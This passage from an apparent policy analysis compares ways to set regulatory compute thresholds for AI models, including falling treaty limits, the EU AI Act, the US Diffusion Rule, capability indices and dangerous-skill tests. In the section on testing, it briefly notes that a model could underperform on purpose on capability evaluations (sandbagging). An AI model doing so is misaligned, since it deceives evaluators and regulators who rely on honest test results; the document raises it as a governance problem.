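Even when a yearly review happens on time, officials still have to choose the new number, and that choice has usually brought delay and lobbying. Heim and Koessler distinguish a fixed value that regulators update from a dynamic value that moves by rule. The thresholds in the EU's AI Act and Executive Order 14110 are fixed. A dynamic threshold could equal the training compute of the largest model at any given time, or a tenth of it. Heim and Koessler would still let regulators override the formula, because officials will learn more about which models are risky.

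The main attraction of a formula is that it moves the threshold unless someone stops it. The EU's fixed threshold has become looser in practice every year since 2023 without anyone deciding that it should. But lawmakers first have to decide which way the threshold should move, and that depends on what they want it to do.

### Holding capability constant or following the largest runs

Suppose lawmakers want the threshold to keep catching models at a given level of capability. It then has to fall as fast as algorithmic efficiency rises:

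threshold after t years = starting threshold ÷ r^t

Here r is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Suppose instead that they want to catch only the largest training runs. The threshold then has to rise as fast as those runs grow:

threshold after t years = starting threshold × g^t

g is the yearly growth in the compute of the largest runs. Both formulas in the table start at 10^25 FLOP, with r = 3 and g = 5. The value for r is the low end of the range that looked defensible earlier, and the value for g is slightly above the 4.6 in Epoch AI's median forecast.

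| Rule | Threshold after two years (FLOP) | Effective compute of a run just below it, in starting-year terms |
|---|---|---|
| Falls threefold a year | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| Stays fixed | 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Rises fivefold a year | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.25 × 10^27 |

After two years, the falling and rising thresholds differ by a factor of 225 (9 × 25). A model trained with 10^25 FLOP uses nine times the compute allowed by the falling threshold and one twenty-fifth of that allowed by the rising one. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year instead of threefold, the thresholds differ by a factor of 2,500.

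The rising formula has the same flaw as the intensity target. "One tenth of the largest run" is a ratio, like tonnes of CO2 per unit of GDP, so the absolute amount can grow while the rule is still met. The wording of the law would be the same every year, but the effective compute of the models just below the threshold would grow 15-fold a year (3 × 5). China's target at least requires the ratio to fall by 17% over five years, whereas a constant tenth is equivalent to an intensity target that requires no cut.

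Sue Wing, Ellerman and Song pointed out that a carbon-intensity target can produce any path of emissions if it changes fast enough, and the same is true of a compute threshold set as a fraction of the largest training run. To hold capability constant, the fraction would have to shrink 15-fold a year, from a tenth of the largest run to a 150th and then to a 2,250th. Lawmakers who wanted that result would do better to set an absolute threshold that falls over time.

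However, a regulator may deliberately raise a threshold as the frontier advances, because the threshold only triggers duties. Heim and Koessler consider models beyond the current frontier the most important to include, since their capabilities may be unprecedented and hard to predict. If a regulator mainly wants an early look at whatever is new, a rising threshold can cover those models and exempt the rest. Heim and Koessler also expect regulators to rely less on precaution as they learn more. If several years of testing show that models at a certain scale are harmless, a precautionary threshold can rise above that scale.

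The EU AI Act supports both readings. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Heim and Koessler take this to mean a set of models that changes over time, because otherwise the drafters would have named a date for legal certainty. On their reading, the threshold should rise with the frontier.

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to take algorithmic improvements into account, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. The article also mentions hardware efficiency. Heim and Koessler suspect this is a misunderstanding, because cheaper chips only bring more developers above the threshold, which is a reason to raise it.

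Advice to the Commission is also divided. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically. People worried about models like DeepSeek-R1 would want it lowered.

Better algorithms can be an argument for moving the threshold in either direction. They let a developer reach a dangerous capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But a lower threshold would start to cover start-ups and academics, who find the duties hardest to bear, and would make oversight expensive for the regulator. Heim and Koessler call this a possible regulatory dilemma. In a working paper cited by Pistillo and colleagues, Winter and Bullock predict that any compute threshold will soon cover both too many models and too few.

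### Treaties with falling limits

Draft treaties to halt the most advanced AI development come closest to a falling threshold. Unlike the laws described so far, they ban training above a certain amount of compute, so the threshold is a limit, like an emissions cap.

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposes a ban above 10^24 FLOP and regulation between 10^21 and 10^24. He says in his summary that both thresholds will need to fall as algorithms improve, but the treaty article does not require a cut or set a rate of decline. It states that dangerous AI will take less compute in future, and it has governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban's threshold. A future international agency would adjust both thresholds.

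Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) gives a similar job to a proposed international body called MAGIC, starting from the same 10^24 FLOP. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the Campaign for AI Safety suggested the same number to the United Nations, to be revised as safety research appears and "if models become smaller". *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes disagreement about whether to count compute used after pre-training, a question any formula would also have to settle.

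The most detailed draft comes from MIRI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that enforces these rules:

- a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP;
- a ban on post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, which includes further training of any model that exists when the agreement begins;
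- approval and monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which may use only methods on an approved list;
- no unmonitored cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

These numbers can change, but not by formula. In an emergency, the head of the coalition's technical body could change them immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. If they disagreed about an emergency cut, the old, looser number would return after 30 days.

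Scher and colleagues accept the figure of threefold a year. To keep the same control over capability, the largest cluster that can go unmonitored would then have to shrink threefold every year, until even ordinary consumer computers needed monitoring. They doubt that this could be done and think it would be wrong to try.

They also expect some progress to come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. A limit that fell steadily would have been far too high right after that invention.

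They propose restricting the research that makes the limit go out of date. States would prohibit work on more capable general-purpose methods and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. In carbon terms, this is like controlling emissions by restraining both emissions per unit of GDP and GDP itself.

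The argument is coherent if the aim is to prevent superintelligence for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Restricting research just to keep a reporting threshold current would be far out of proportion. A government that wants only notifications and safety tests has to accept algorithmic progress, so it needs to know how far it can usefully lower a threshold.

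### How far down can a threshold go?

An H100 can perform 989 trillion FLOP per second at the precision Scher and colleagues use to count FLOP. Running at full speed for a year, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, and 16 chips perform about 5 × 10^23. The table shows how long a threshold would take to fall from 10^25 FLOP to each of those amounts.

| Fall in the threshold per year | Until 16 H100s could reach it in a year | Until one H100 could reach it in a year |
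|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 years | 5.3 years |
| 10 times | 1.3 years | 2.5 years |
| 20 times | 1 year | 1.9 years |
| 60 times | 9 months | 1.4 years |

Real chips run below their rated speed but get faster with each generation, and correcting for these two facts would move the estimate in opposite directions. Starting from the American states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP would add about two years to the estimate at the threefold annual rate and one year at the tenfold rate.

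Under the treaty, a cluster of 16 H100s would need two years at full speed to reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP, so Scher and colleagues consider it slow enough to leave unmonitored. If the limit fell threefold, the same cluster could break it in eight months, and a second threefold cut would shorten that to less than three months. Anyone who lowers the limit on training runs therefore has to lower the cluster size allowed without monitoring too, or illegal runs could go unnoticed.

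Inspecting large data centres also becomes harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its work. Inspectors check the register, partly by running some of the declared work again, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for an illegal run.

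A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 H100-hours at full speed, which a data centre with 100,000 H100s can complete in under three hours. To rule out such a run there, inspectors would have to account for all but about 0.03% of the centre's yearly work. Two threefold cuts in the limit would reduce that margin to 0.004%. Scher and Thiergart already rate this kind of verification as difficult. They add that developers may learn to spread a run over many sites, in which case even fairly small data centres would need monitoring.

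*The Closing Window* describes the end point, at which a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model and controls on compute would probably be infeasible. Its author, Peter Barnett of MIRI, considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since governments can't make researchers forget a published method. He also warns that controls on training do little once a dangerous model exists, because a cluster of only a few chips can run a model that might have taken 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train.

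A domestic reporting rule would become impractical much earlier, because the regulator would have too many models to handle. At least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by 2025, and a threshold that started at 10^25 would reach that level in about four years if it fell threefold a year, or two years if it fell tenfold. The European Commission estimates that a 10^25 FLOP run costs tens of millions, which implies that a 10^23 run would cost hundreds of thousands, an amount a university department might manage. Lawmakers could lower the burden by requiring less for the smallest models covered, for example a one-page notification. But unless the formula had a minimum, a rule meant for a few powerful models would eventually cover nearly everyone who trains a model.

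### Thresholds tied to the largest run

A threshold set at a fraction of the largest training run avoids that problem. It rises as training runs grow, so the number of models above it should stay much steadier than under a fixed threshold. A variant could cover the few developers with the largest runs, whatever the size of those runs, which would keep the regulator's workload almost constant.

Both versions make coverage depend on what rivals do. A company about to train a model would have to know the size of the largest run, which its competitors often keep secret. That conflicts with California's preference for definitions that let a company know in advance whether the law applies. A regulator could publish the number once a year, but it would again have to estimate compute from whatever developers disclose.

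The largest run is also a poor guide to which models are most capable. OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4 with around a fifth of the training compute, so a threshold set at the size of the largest run would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5. A threshold at a tenth of the largest run would have covered both. But DeepSeek-R1 used only about a tenth of the compute that Epoch estimates for o1, so it would have been borderline at best even under this lower threshold.

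One company can move the threshold for everyone, too. If a developer uses five times as much compute as it needs, the threshold rises fivefold, and other companies' models fall below it without having become any safer. The formula must also specify whether it refers to the largest run ever or the largest recent one. These could differ if it became common for newer models to take less compute than their predecessors, as GPT-5 very likely did compared with GPT-4.5.

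### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that tied part of a compute threshold to the best open-weight model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes it as an interim final rule that tightened controls on advanced chips and added a control on the parameters of certain closed models. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* says the new control covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which the bureau considered a reasonable proxy for performance. Sending such a model's parameters to any other country would have required a licence.

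Open-weight models were exempt, because American export law does not cover published software and technology. That left a gap for companies that took an open-weight model, trained it further and kept the result private. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the exemption covered such a model unless the additional training exceeded the higher of two amounts:

- 2.5 × 10^25 operations;
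- 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model.

The threshold could never fall below 2.5 × 10^25 operations, but it would rise once the best open model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. If that model had taken 4 × 10^26, for example, a company could have added up to 10^26 operations before needing a licence.

Controls can be relaxed as freely available models improve, because it makes little sense to restrict something that a hostile country can already download. This approach resembles the lowest useful limit that Goodman and colleagues defined for computer exports.

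That is a better reason for raising a threshold than the growth of budgets, because the index reflects what people can get without a licence. But it measures what is available by training compute, so it misses gains in efficiency. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, probably took about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A quarter of that is 2.4 × 10^24, which is below the minimum, so V4-Pro would not have affected the threshold, whereas a formula based on capability would have had to respond to it.

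The formula was never tested in practice because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025, two days before companies were due to comply, that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

### A measured index or a fixed schedule?

A threshold can fall by formula without anyone measuring efficiency. Lawmakers could announce that they will divide it by three every January. That threshold's degree of indexation would be 0, as in Pizer's proposal to fix carbon tonnages from a GDP forecast. With an indexed threshold, a regulator would instead estimate each year's gain in efficiency and divide the threshold by that gain.

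Newell and Pizer's rule for choosing between indexed and fixed pollution limits can help here, but applying it to compute is an extrapolation. The inputs below are assumptions chosen to show how the rule works.

Suppose the schedule lowers the threshold tenfold a year. The true gain in efficiency typically differs from that by a factor of 2 in either direction, and the regulator's estimate typically misses the true gain by a factor of 4. On a logarithmic scale, the second error is twice the first. If the two errors are unrelated, the estimate varies √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2, times as much as the true gain, and the correlation between them is 1 ÷ 2.2, or about 0.45. Under Newell and Pizer's rule, the index is better only if 2.2 is less than about 2 × 0.45, or 0.9. It is well above that, so the schedule is better.

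Fully indexing a compute threshold to measured efficiency beats a preset schedule only if the typical error in measuring efficiency is smaller than the typical error in forecasting it. Published estimates of efficiency growth range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, which gives little confidence that the measurements are accurate enough. After two years, a fully indexed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would fall to 1.1 × 10^24 at the lower rate and 2.8 × 10^21 at the higher one, a 400-fold difference.

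Part of that spread exists because researchers measured different things over different years, and a law could settle on one definition. But a single definition would remove only some of the noise, because results within individual studies also changed greatly with the choice of models.

Partial indexation is a possible compromise. The threshold would follow the schedule, and the measured gain would adjust it only slightly:

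threshold = scheduled threshold × (scheduled gain ÷ measured gain)^h

Under the assumptions above, the best value of h, the degree of indexation, is 1 ÷ (1² + 2²), or 0.2. The table shows the threshold one year after it was 10^25 FLOP.

| Measured gain in the year | Schedule only (h = 0) | Partly indexed (h = 0.2) | Fully indexed (h = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
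| 10 times | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 60 times | 10^24 | 7.0 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |

Newell and Pizer show that the best partial index is never worse than a fixed limit, and that it captures a share of the benefit of perfect knowledge equal to the square of the correlation, which here is 0.45², or about a fifth. That would be worth having if lawmakers knew the right h, but they would have to guess it, and the carbon studies disagreed badly about it even with decades of GDP data. If society becomes better at coping with a given capability, so that the ideal threshold falls more slowly than efficiency rises, the best h is lower still.

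Timing is another weakness of indexing. Newell and Pizer note that an index helps little if its information arrives after firms have made their decisions. Researchers estimate efficiency gains from released models, while companies plan large training runs months ahead. An indexed threshold would either apply last year's gain to this year's runs or change while those runs are under way.

Their rule also treats a limit that is too loose as no worse than one that is equally too tight. This seems wrong for a threshold that triggers only a notification, since setting it too low creates some paperwork for companies, while setting it too high could leave a dangerous model unexamined. That is a reason to lower the threshold somewhat faster than the best guess. The two errors are closer to equally harmful when the threshold triggers the EU's full set of duties.

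### Who would calculate the index?

A developer knows better than anyone how much more efficient its methods have become. If the threshold falls as measured efficiency rises, companies just below it have a reason to understate how much they have improved. They could publish less about their methods, or withhold compute figures for the small, strong models that show the fastest progress. The largest developers might prefer a high estimate of efficiency gains, because they are already above the threshold and a faster fall would impose the same duties on their smaller rivals.

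MIRI published the highest estimate of progress and also campaigns for strict limits on training, so companies would object if a law adopted its number. MIRI's own treaty draft, though, relies on the much lower figure of threefold a year. Epoch AI is the natural alternative, but its estimates depend on what companies disclose. A government could give the job of estimating progress to a testing body such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which would have to defend its method in public and possibly in court.

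A threshold tied to the largest run would instead tempt the company with that run to count its FLOP generously. That company is covered whatever it reports, so it loses nothing from a high count, and every other company benefits from the higher threshold. Honest counts can also differ, so Scher and colleagues had to specify that a run's compute is the higher of its actual number of operations and its equivalent in 16-bit operations.

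Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and the UK have no independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers report. NVIDIA's H100 already contains counters that record its operations, but they were designed to find faults, and a determined owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites estimates that secure meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and about 4 more years to spread widely enough. By then, a threshold falling threefold a year would have dropped by a factor of several hundred or more.

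Governments can bias an index too. China's officials changed the definition of carbon intensity just as the old measure showed a missed target, and a ministry that wanted to attract AI companies could similarly choose a convenient set of benchmarks.

A schedule needs no yearly measurement, so companies would fight over the rate once, when lawmakers write it into law, and would know the threshold years ahead. But the rate may turn out to be wrong, especially if AI systems speed up AI research. Regular reviews could correct it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a survey of American federal agencies, all of which reported that periodic reviews had improved their rules at least some of the time. Agencies were more likely to carry out reviews when they had a clear interval, such as "at least every X years". Pistillo and colleagues also say Congress could let an agency put a change into effect before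 taking public comments, which would help if a new method suddenly made the schedule too slow.

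## Can the threshold be set on capability instead of compute?

Schedules and indexes keep a compute threshold roughly in line with what models can do, but lawmakers could base the trigger directly on capability. They could adjust the FLOP count for better algorithms, use a model's score on a general scale, or test for particular dangerous skills. They could also use compute as an easy first check to decide which models to test, or regulate companies by size instead of regulating individual models. Most of these designs handle efficiency gains better than a plain FLOP count does, but under several of them a developer can't tell before training whether the law will apply.

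### Effective compute as the legal unit

Under this design, duties begin when a model's training compute, multiplied by an official efficiency factor, exceeds a set amount. With a factor of 6, a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would count as 1.2 × 10^25 and cross the EU's threshold. Heim and Koessler consider the metric highly promising but advise regulators not to use it yet. They think it currently suits companies better, because a developer has the data to calculate it and can use it to decide when in a training run to do safety tests. They cite the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as examples.

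The efficiency factor is the compute that a base-year method would have needed to match the model, divided by the compute the developer used. The developer can report the compute it used, but nobody can observe the base-year figure, because that training run never took place.

Researchers can't tell from a single model how much of its capability comes from compute and how much from its algorithms and data. The equation that Ho and colleagues used to relate capability to compute has two unknowns, k (the gain from extra compute) and b (the quality of the algorithms and data), and one model supplies only one value each for capability and compute. To separate k from b, researchers need several models of different sizes trained in the same way, and a value of b for the base year to compare with.

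The choice of those models can decide a developer's legal status. Take a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP whose methods are one year of average frontier progress ahead of the base year. The estimates of k from Meta's three LLaMA generations gave very different values for a year of progress:

| Models used to estimate k | Efficiency factor | Effective compute of the run | Above the EU's 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
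| LLaMA 2 | 4 | 8 × 10^24 | No |
| Average of the three generations | 6 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 20 | 4 × 10^25 | Yes |

The factor also depends on what the regulator means by "match". The regulator could compare models by loss, which changes smoothly with compute and is fairly easy to check. But Heim and Koessler point out that effective compute tied to loss tracks risk no better than plain training compute, even though it appears to. Benchmark scores are closer to the real concern, but they can jump suddenly as compute rises, and the factor would jump with them.

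A regulator could avoid measuring each model by announcing a single factor each year by which all developers multiply their training compute. Developers would then know before training whether a run would cross the threshold. However, multiplying every run's compute by 3 has the same effect as dividing the threshold by 3, so this is equivalent to a scheduled threshold. It would also overstate the effective compute of inefficient developers. Grok 4 would be assigned about five times the effective compute of GPT-5, despite their similar performance.

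A separate factor for each model would correct that error, but only after the developer had trained and tested the model. By then the regulator has the test scores, and converting them into FLOP adds the uncertainty in k but no information about the model, so it would be simpler to set the legal threshold as a test score.

### A score on a capability index

The scale that Ho and colleagues built is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI updates as new results arrive. It works rather like chess ratings, which compare players who have never met. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The predicted score is

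score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The formula predicts a score of 50% when a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. The researchers used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores together. The data do not determine the units, so the researchers fixed them by giving one benchmark, a common-sense reading test called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

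If a law had imposed duties on every model above 2.0 on this scale, GPT-4 (1.60) would have been exempt, although training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's o1-mini (2.16), o3-mini (2.29) and o4-mini (2.47) would have been covered, although Epoch thinks each took less than 10^25. This rule would sort these models better than the EU's threshold does, and it would still work as algorithms improve. But Ho and colleagues designed the scale to track progress, and using it to set a legal threshold would demand much more of it.

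The first difficulty is that benchmarks saturate. On WinoGrande, the formula predicts 83% for GPT-4 and only 93% for GPT-5, which was released almost two and a half years later. If WinoGrande were the only test, one extra percentage point at GPT-5's level would raise a model's estimated capability by about 0.16 units, equal to three and a half months of frontier progress. At a score of 50%, the same point would add 0.04 units, or less than a month. A handful of faulty questions on a nearly saturated benchmark could therefore wrongly place a company above or below the threshold.

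Combining benchmarks reduces this problem as long as somebody keeps adding harder ones. But few models do well on new benchmarks at first, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are. A model that did unusually well on one could then get too high a rating. Later results would correct the error, but because the method estimates all the numbers together, the correction would also shift other models' ratings. A company could cross the legal threshold, or drop back below it, without changing its model. Lawmakers could prevent this by freezing one version of the index, but a frozen index would saturate within a few years.

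Selective testing is harder to deal with. On the published scale, o1 scores 2.28 and Claude Opus 4 scores 2.26, so a line at 2.27 would cover one and exempt the other. The gap between publicised and other benchmarks is 0.12 units, which is not statistically significant but is six times the difference between those two models. That gap arose when companies had no legal reason to influence their scores. With a law in force, a developer near the line would want low scores, and could submit results from tests that don't suit its model or allow the model less time to reason. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that estimates vary with how people run the tests, and much of their data comes from outside sources with no common procedure.

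The choice of benchmarks would favour some companies over others. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the scale predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models show the reverse pattern. Anthropic would therefore score lower on an index with many image benchmarks, and Google on one with many coding benchmarks, so each would have an interest in that version. A regulator could choose the benchmarks and run the tests itself. This would stop companies from picking results, but the regulator would still have to decide what belongs in the index.

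A single capability score is also a poor measure of danger. GLM-5.3 can turn published security fixes into working attacks, yet it trails the best closed models by several months. A threshold set near the frontier could miss it, and one low enough to include it would also cover many models without comparable skill.

The index may be more useful for deciding when to revise a compute threshold. In simulated data, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. If regulators use such a signal only as a reason to review the threshold, it doesn't matter much whether a given model scores 2.26 or 2.28.

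### Tests for specific dangerous abilities

A more direct law would name dangerous skills, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help, and attach duties to any model that has them. Companies already use such thresholds in their own safety frameworks. If a better algorithm lets a developer reach a dangerous skill with a tenth of the compute, the law would still apply to the model.

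The main weakness of a capability threshold is that test results come only after training. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level of its own framework. Less than a month earlier, the company had said only that it could not rule this out. The model already existed by then, so someone could have stolen it or misused it inside the company before its classification was settled. Under a compute threshold, a regulator can learn of a training run before it starts. Developers could try to forecast a model's capabilities, but Heim and Koessler consider such forecasts highly unreliable because forecasters disagree so much.

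Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) shows how much judgement capability thresholds leave to the developer. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups that wanted to do harm, but concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The conclusion may well be right, because a model could help a capable team without enabling it to invent a new weapon. But Anthropic wrote the definition, chose the tests and interpreted the results. A legal threshold would need someone outside the company to do at least one of these.

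Proving that a model lacks a skill is also hard. A tester may not have found the right prompt, since small changes to a prompt can alter the answer a great deal. Developers can choose tests the model is likely to fail, or train it to fail them. Heim and Koessler also raise the possibility that a model could underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. All these problems make a dangerous model more likely to be judged harmless. A cautious regulator would therefore set the threshold well below the level of skill it fears, or treat a doubtful result as evidence that the model has the skill.

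In 2024 Heim and Koessler wrote that regulators might lack the expertise to check capability tests and that no mature industry of outside testers existed. The EU has begun to address this with a regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, that covers how the Commission evaluates general-purpose models, how developers must give it access and how it appoints independent experts (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026). It is too early to know how well the regulation works when a developer doesn't want to cooperate.

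Heim and Koessler note that a law could in principle go further and use estimates of risk, meaning how likely a model is to cause harm and how much. Those estimates would account for improvements in defences as well as in models. But there is little history of such harm to estimate from, so Heim and Koessler would let the estimates inform decisions without determining them.

### A low compute threshold followed by tests

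Heim and Koessler would use compute to select which models to examine, and capability tests to decide which duties apply to them. They call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds "misguided", because the two serve different purposes.

If crossing the first threshold puts very little burden on a developer, lawmakers can set it low. Moving it from 10^25 FLOP to 10^23 would keep models with a given skill above the threshold for about four more years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, and for two more years if it falls tenfold. The threshold would still go out of date at the same speed. Hundreds of models have already passed 10^23 FLOP, so the second stage would have to begin with an inexpensive check, such as a standard set of automated tests, and save expert testing for the models that score well.

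The EU already has most of what a capability-based threshold would need. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. This test is indicative, so a model that only transcribes speech would not count, however much compute was used to train it. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source releases.

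The systemic-risk duties start at 10^25 FLOP, but a developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, using benchmark results or forecasts of them. The developer has to estimate the training compute before the main run starts and, if the estimate is above the threshold, notify the Commission within two weeks. It can submit its argument with the notification. The burden of proof is on the developer, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't cite its safeguards as evidence, because the Commission considers that a well-protected model still presents the risks. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end on the day it tells the developer.

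For models below 10^25 FLOP, the Commission has to act first, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Article 51(1) requires the model to have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced ones, and Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider:

- the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the training compute;
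- the types of input and output;
- the model's capabilities;
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end users.

The European Commission also says in its FAQ that a model's autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive. The duties begin when the Commission informs the developer, which can ask for a reassessment six months later.

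In principle, this power could reach a model like DeepSeek-R1. But someone has to notice the model first, because a developer below 10^25 FLOP has no duty to notify the Commission or test for systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026) gives the scientific panel's size as 60 members and does not name any model that the Commission has designated. The panel held only its second regular meeting on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The EU therefore has a first stage at 10^23 FLOP and a power to act below 10^25, but no routine testing of models between those two levels.

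The standard for designation creates another gap because it moves with the frontier. The Commission says in its guidelines that high-impact capabilities are not a fixed level, since the most advanced models keep improving. Heim and Koessler read the Act the same way. Officials therefore ask whether a model is among the best, when the public may care more about whether it is dangerous. A model six months behind the frontier might fail the capability test, and the Commission would have to rely on its impact to designate it. The developer of a model above 10^25 FLOP could even cite the same six months to seek an exemption. A standard defined relative to the frontier loosens in absolute terms every year, as would a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run.

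The Commission could correct this by using its power to add benchmarks that measure a particular dangerous skill at a fixed level. A model that reached that level would stay in the category even as the frontier advanced, until the Commission decided that the skill no longer mattered.

Distillation can also get a model past the first stage. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but not the compute used to train the model that generated it, so a small model trained mostly on a large model's output can have a low total. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, call this the distillation loophole and would also count the compute used to train the large model. They would make an exception for openly available models, since anyone can already use those. They suggest that the exception might not cover models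 the same developer had released in the previous six months or so, to prevent a company from publishing a half-finished model and building on it with a fresh count.

### Regulating the company

A law could also attach its duties to companies. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and suggested a company's spending on AI as a possible trigger. Casper and colleagues note that lawmakers may prefer to regulate developers or families of models, because two models may differ only by a little fine-tuning and subjecting both to the full requirements could duplicate work. The Commission already takes a step in that direction by treating every version that a developer builds from one pre-training run as the same model.

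A company knows its budget before it trains anything, and auditors can check its accounts. The law would cover a large developer's small models along with its big ones, so efficiency gains matter less, and OpenAI's o-series mini models, for example, would need no separate test. Duties such as protecting models from theft fit a company better than a single model, since they apply to everything it has in development.

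But a spending threshold also goes out of date for companies below it. Hardware has improved roughly 32-fold in ten years, or about 1.4-fold a year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a company just under a fixed spending threshold can increase its effective compute about 4.2-fold a year, compared with threefold for a company just under a fixed FLOP threshold. Efficient newcomers are the hardest case for both designs.

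The American state laws use revenue instead of spending, and only as a second condition, alongside the compute threshold, for the heaviest duties. Revenue is easy to verify but a poor measure of danger, because a well-funded start-up can train a very capable model before it has many customers. Since the compute threshold must also be met, even a rich company is exempt from the law altogether if its training methods are efficient enough that it never needs a run above 10^26 operations.

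Casper and colleagues recommend the opposite arrangement, in which exceeding either a cost threshold or a compute threshold triggers duties. They reason that developers can substitute one for the other. Text written by experts is expensive but takes no compute, while text generated by a model is cheap but takes a lot of compute. Records of one can also make up for missing records of the other. A company that buys answers from another developer's model may not know how many FLOP they took, but it has the invoice. Casper and colleagues also count legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer, so that companies can't stay under both thresholds by splitting a project.

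### Comparing the designs

The table's gaming and cost ratings for training compute and dangerous-skill tests follow Heim and Koessler's scores. The other entries are rougher judgements.

| Trigger | Known before training? | Resistant to efficiency gains? | Hard to game? | Cheap to administer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed training compute | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Effective compute, one factor a year | Yes | Partly, if the factor is right | Fairly | Fairly |
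| Effective compute, one factor per model | No | Yes | Moderately | No |
| Score on a capability index | No | Yes | No, unless the regulator runs the tests | Fairly |
| Tests for dangerous skills | No | Yes | No, or only moderately | Moderately |
| Low compute threshold, then tests | The first stage is, the duties are not | Mostly, until models slip under the first stage | The first stage is, the tests less so | Depends on the number of models |
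| Company spending or revenue | Yes | For large companies' models, but not for small rivals | Moderately | Yes |

Every trigger that a developer can check before training is based on operations or money, while those that keep up with better algorithms can only be checked on a finished model. The two-stage design avoids this problem by using the operation count first and tests later. Its cost is the hardest to judge, because it depends on how many models reach the second stage and how many of those a cheap set of tests can safely clear.
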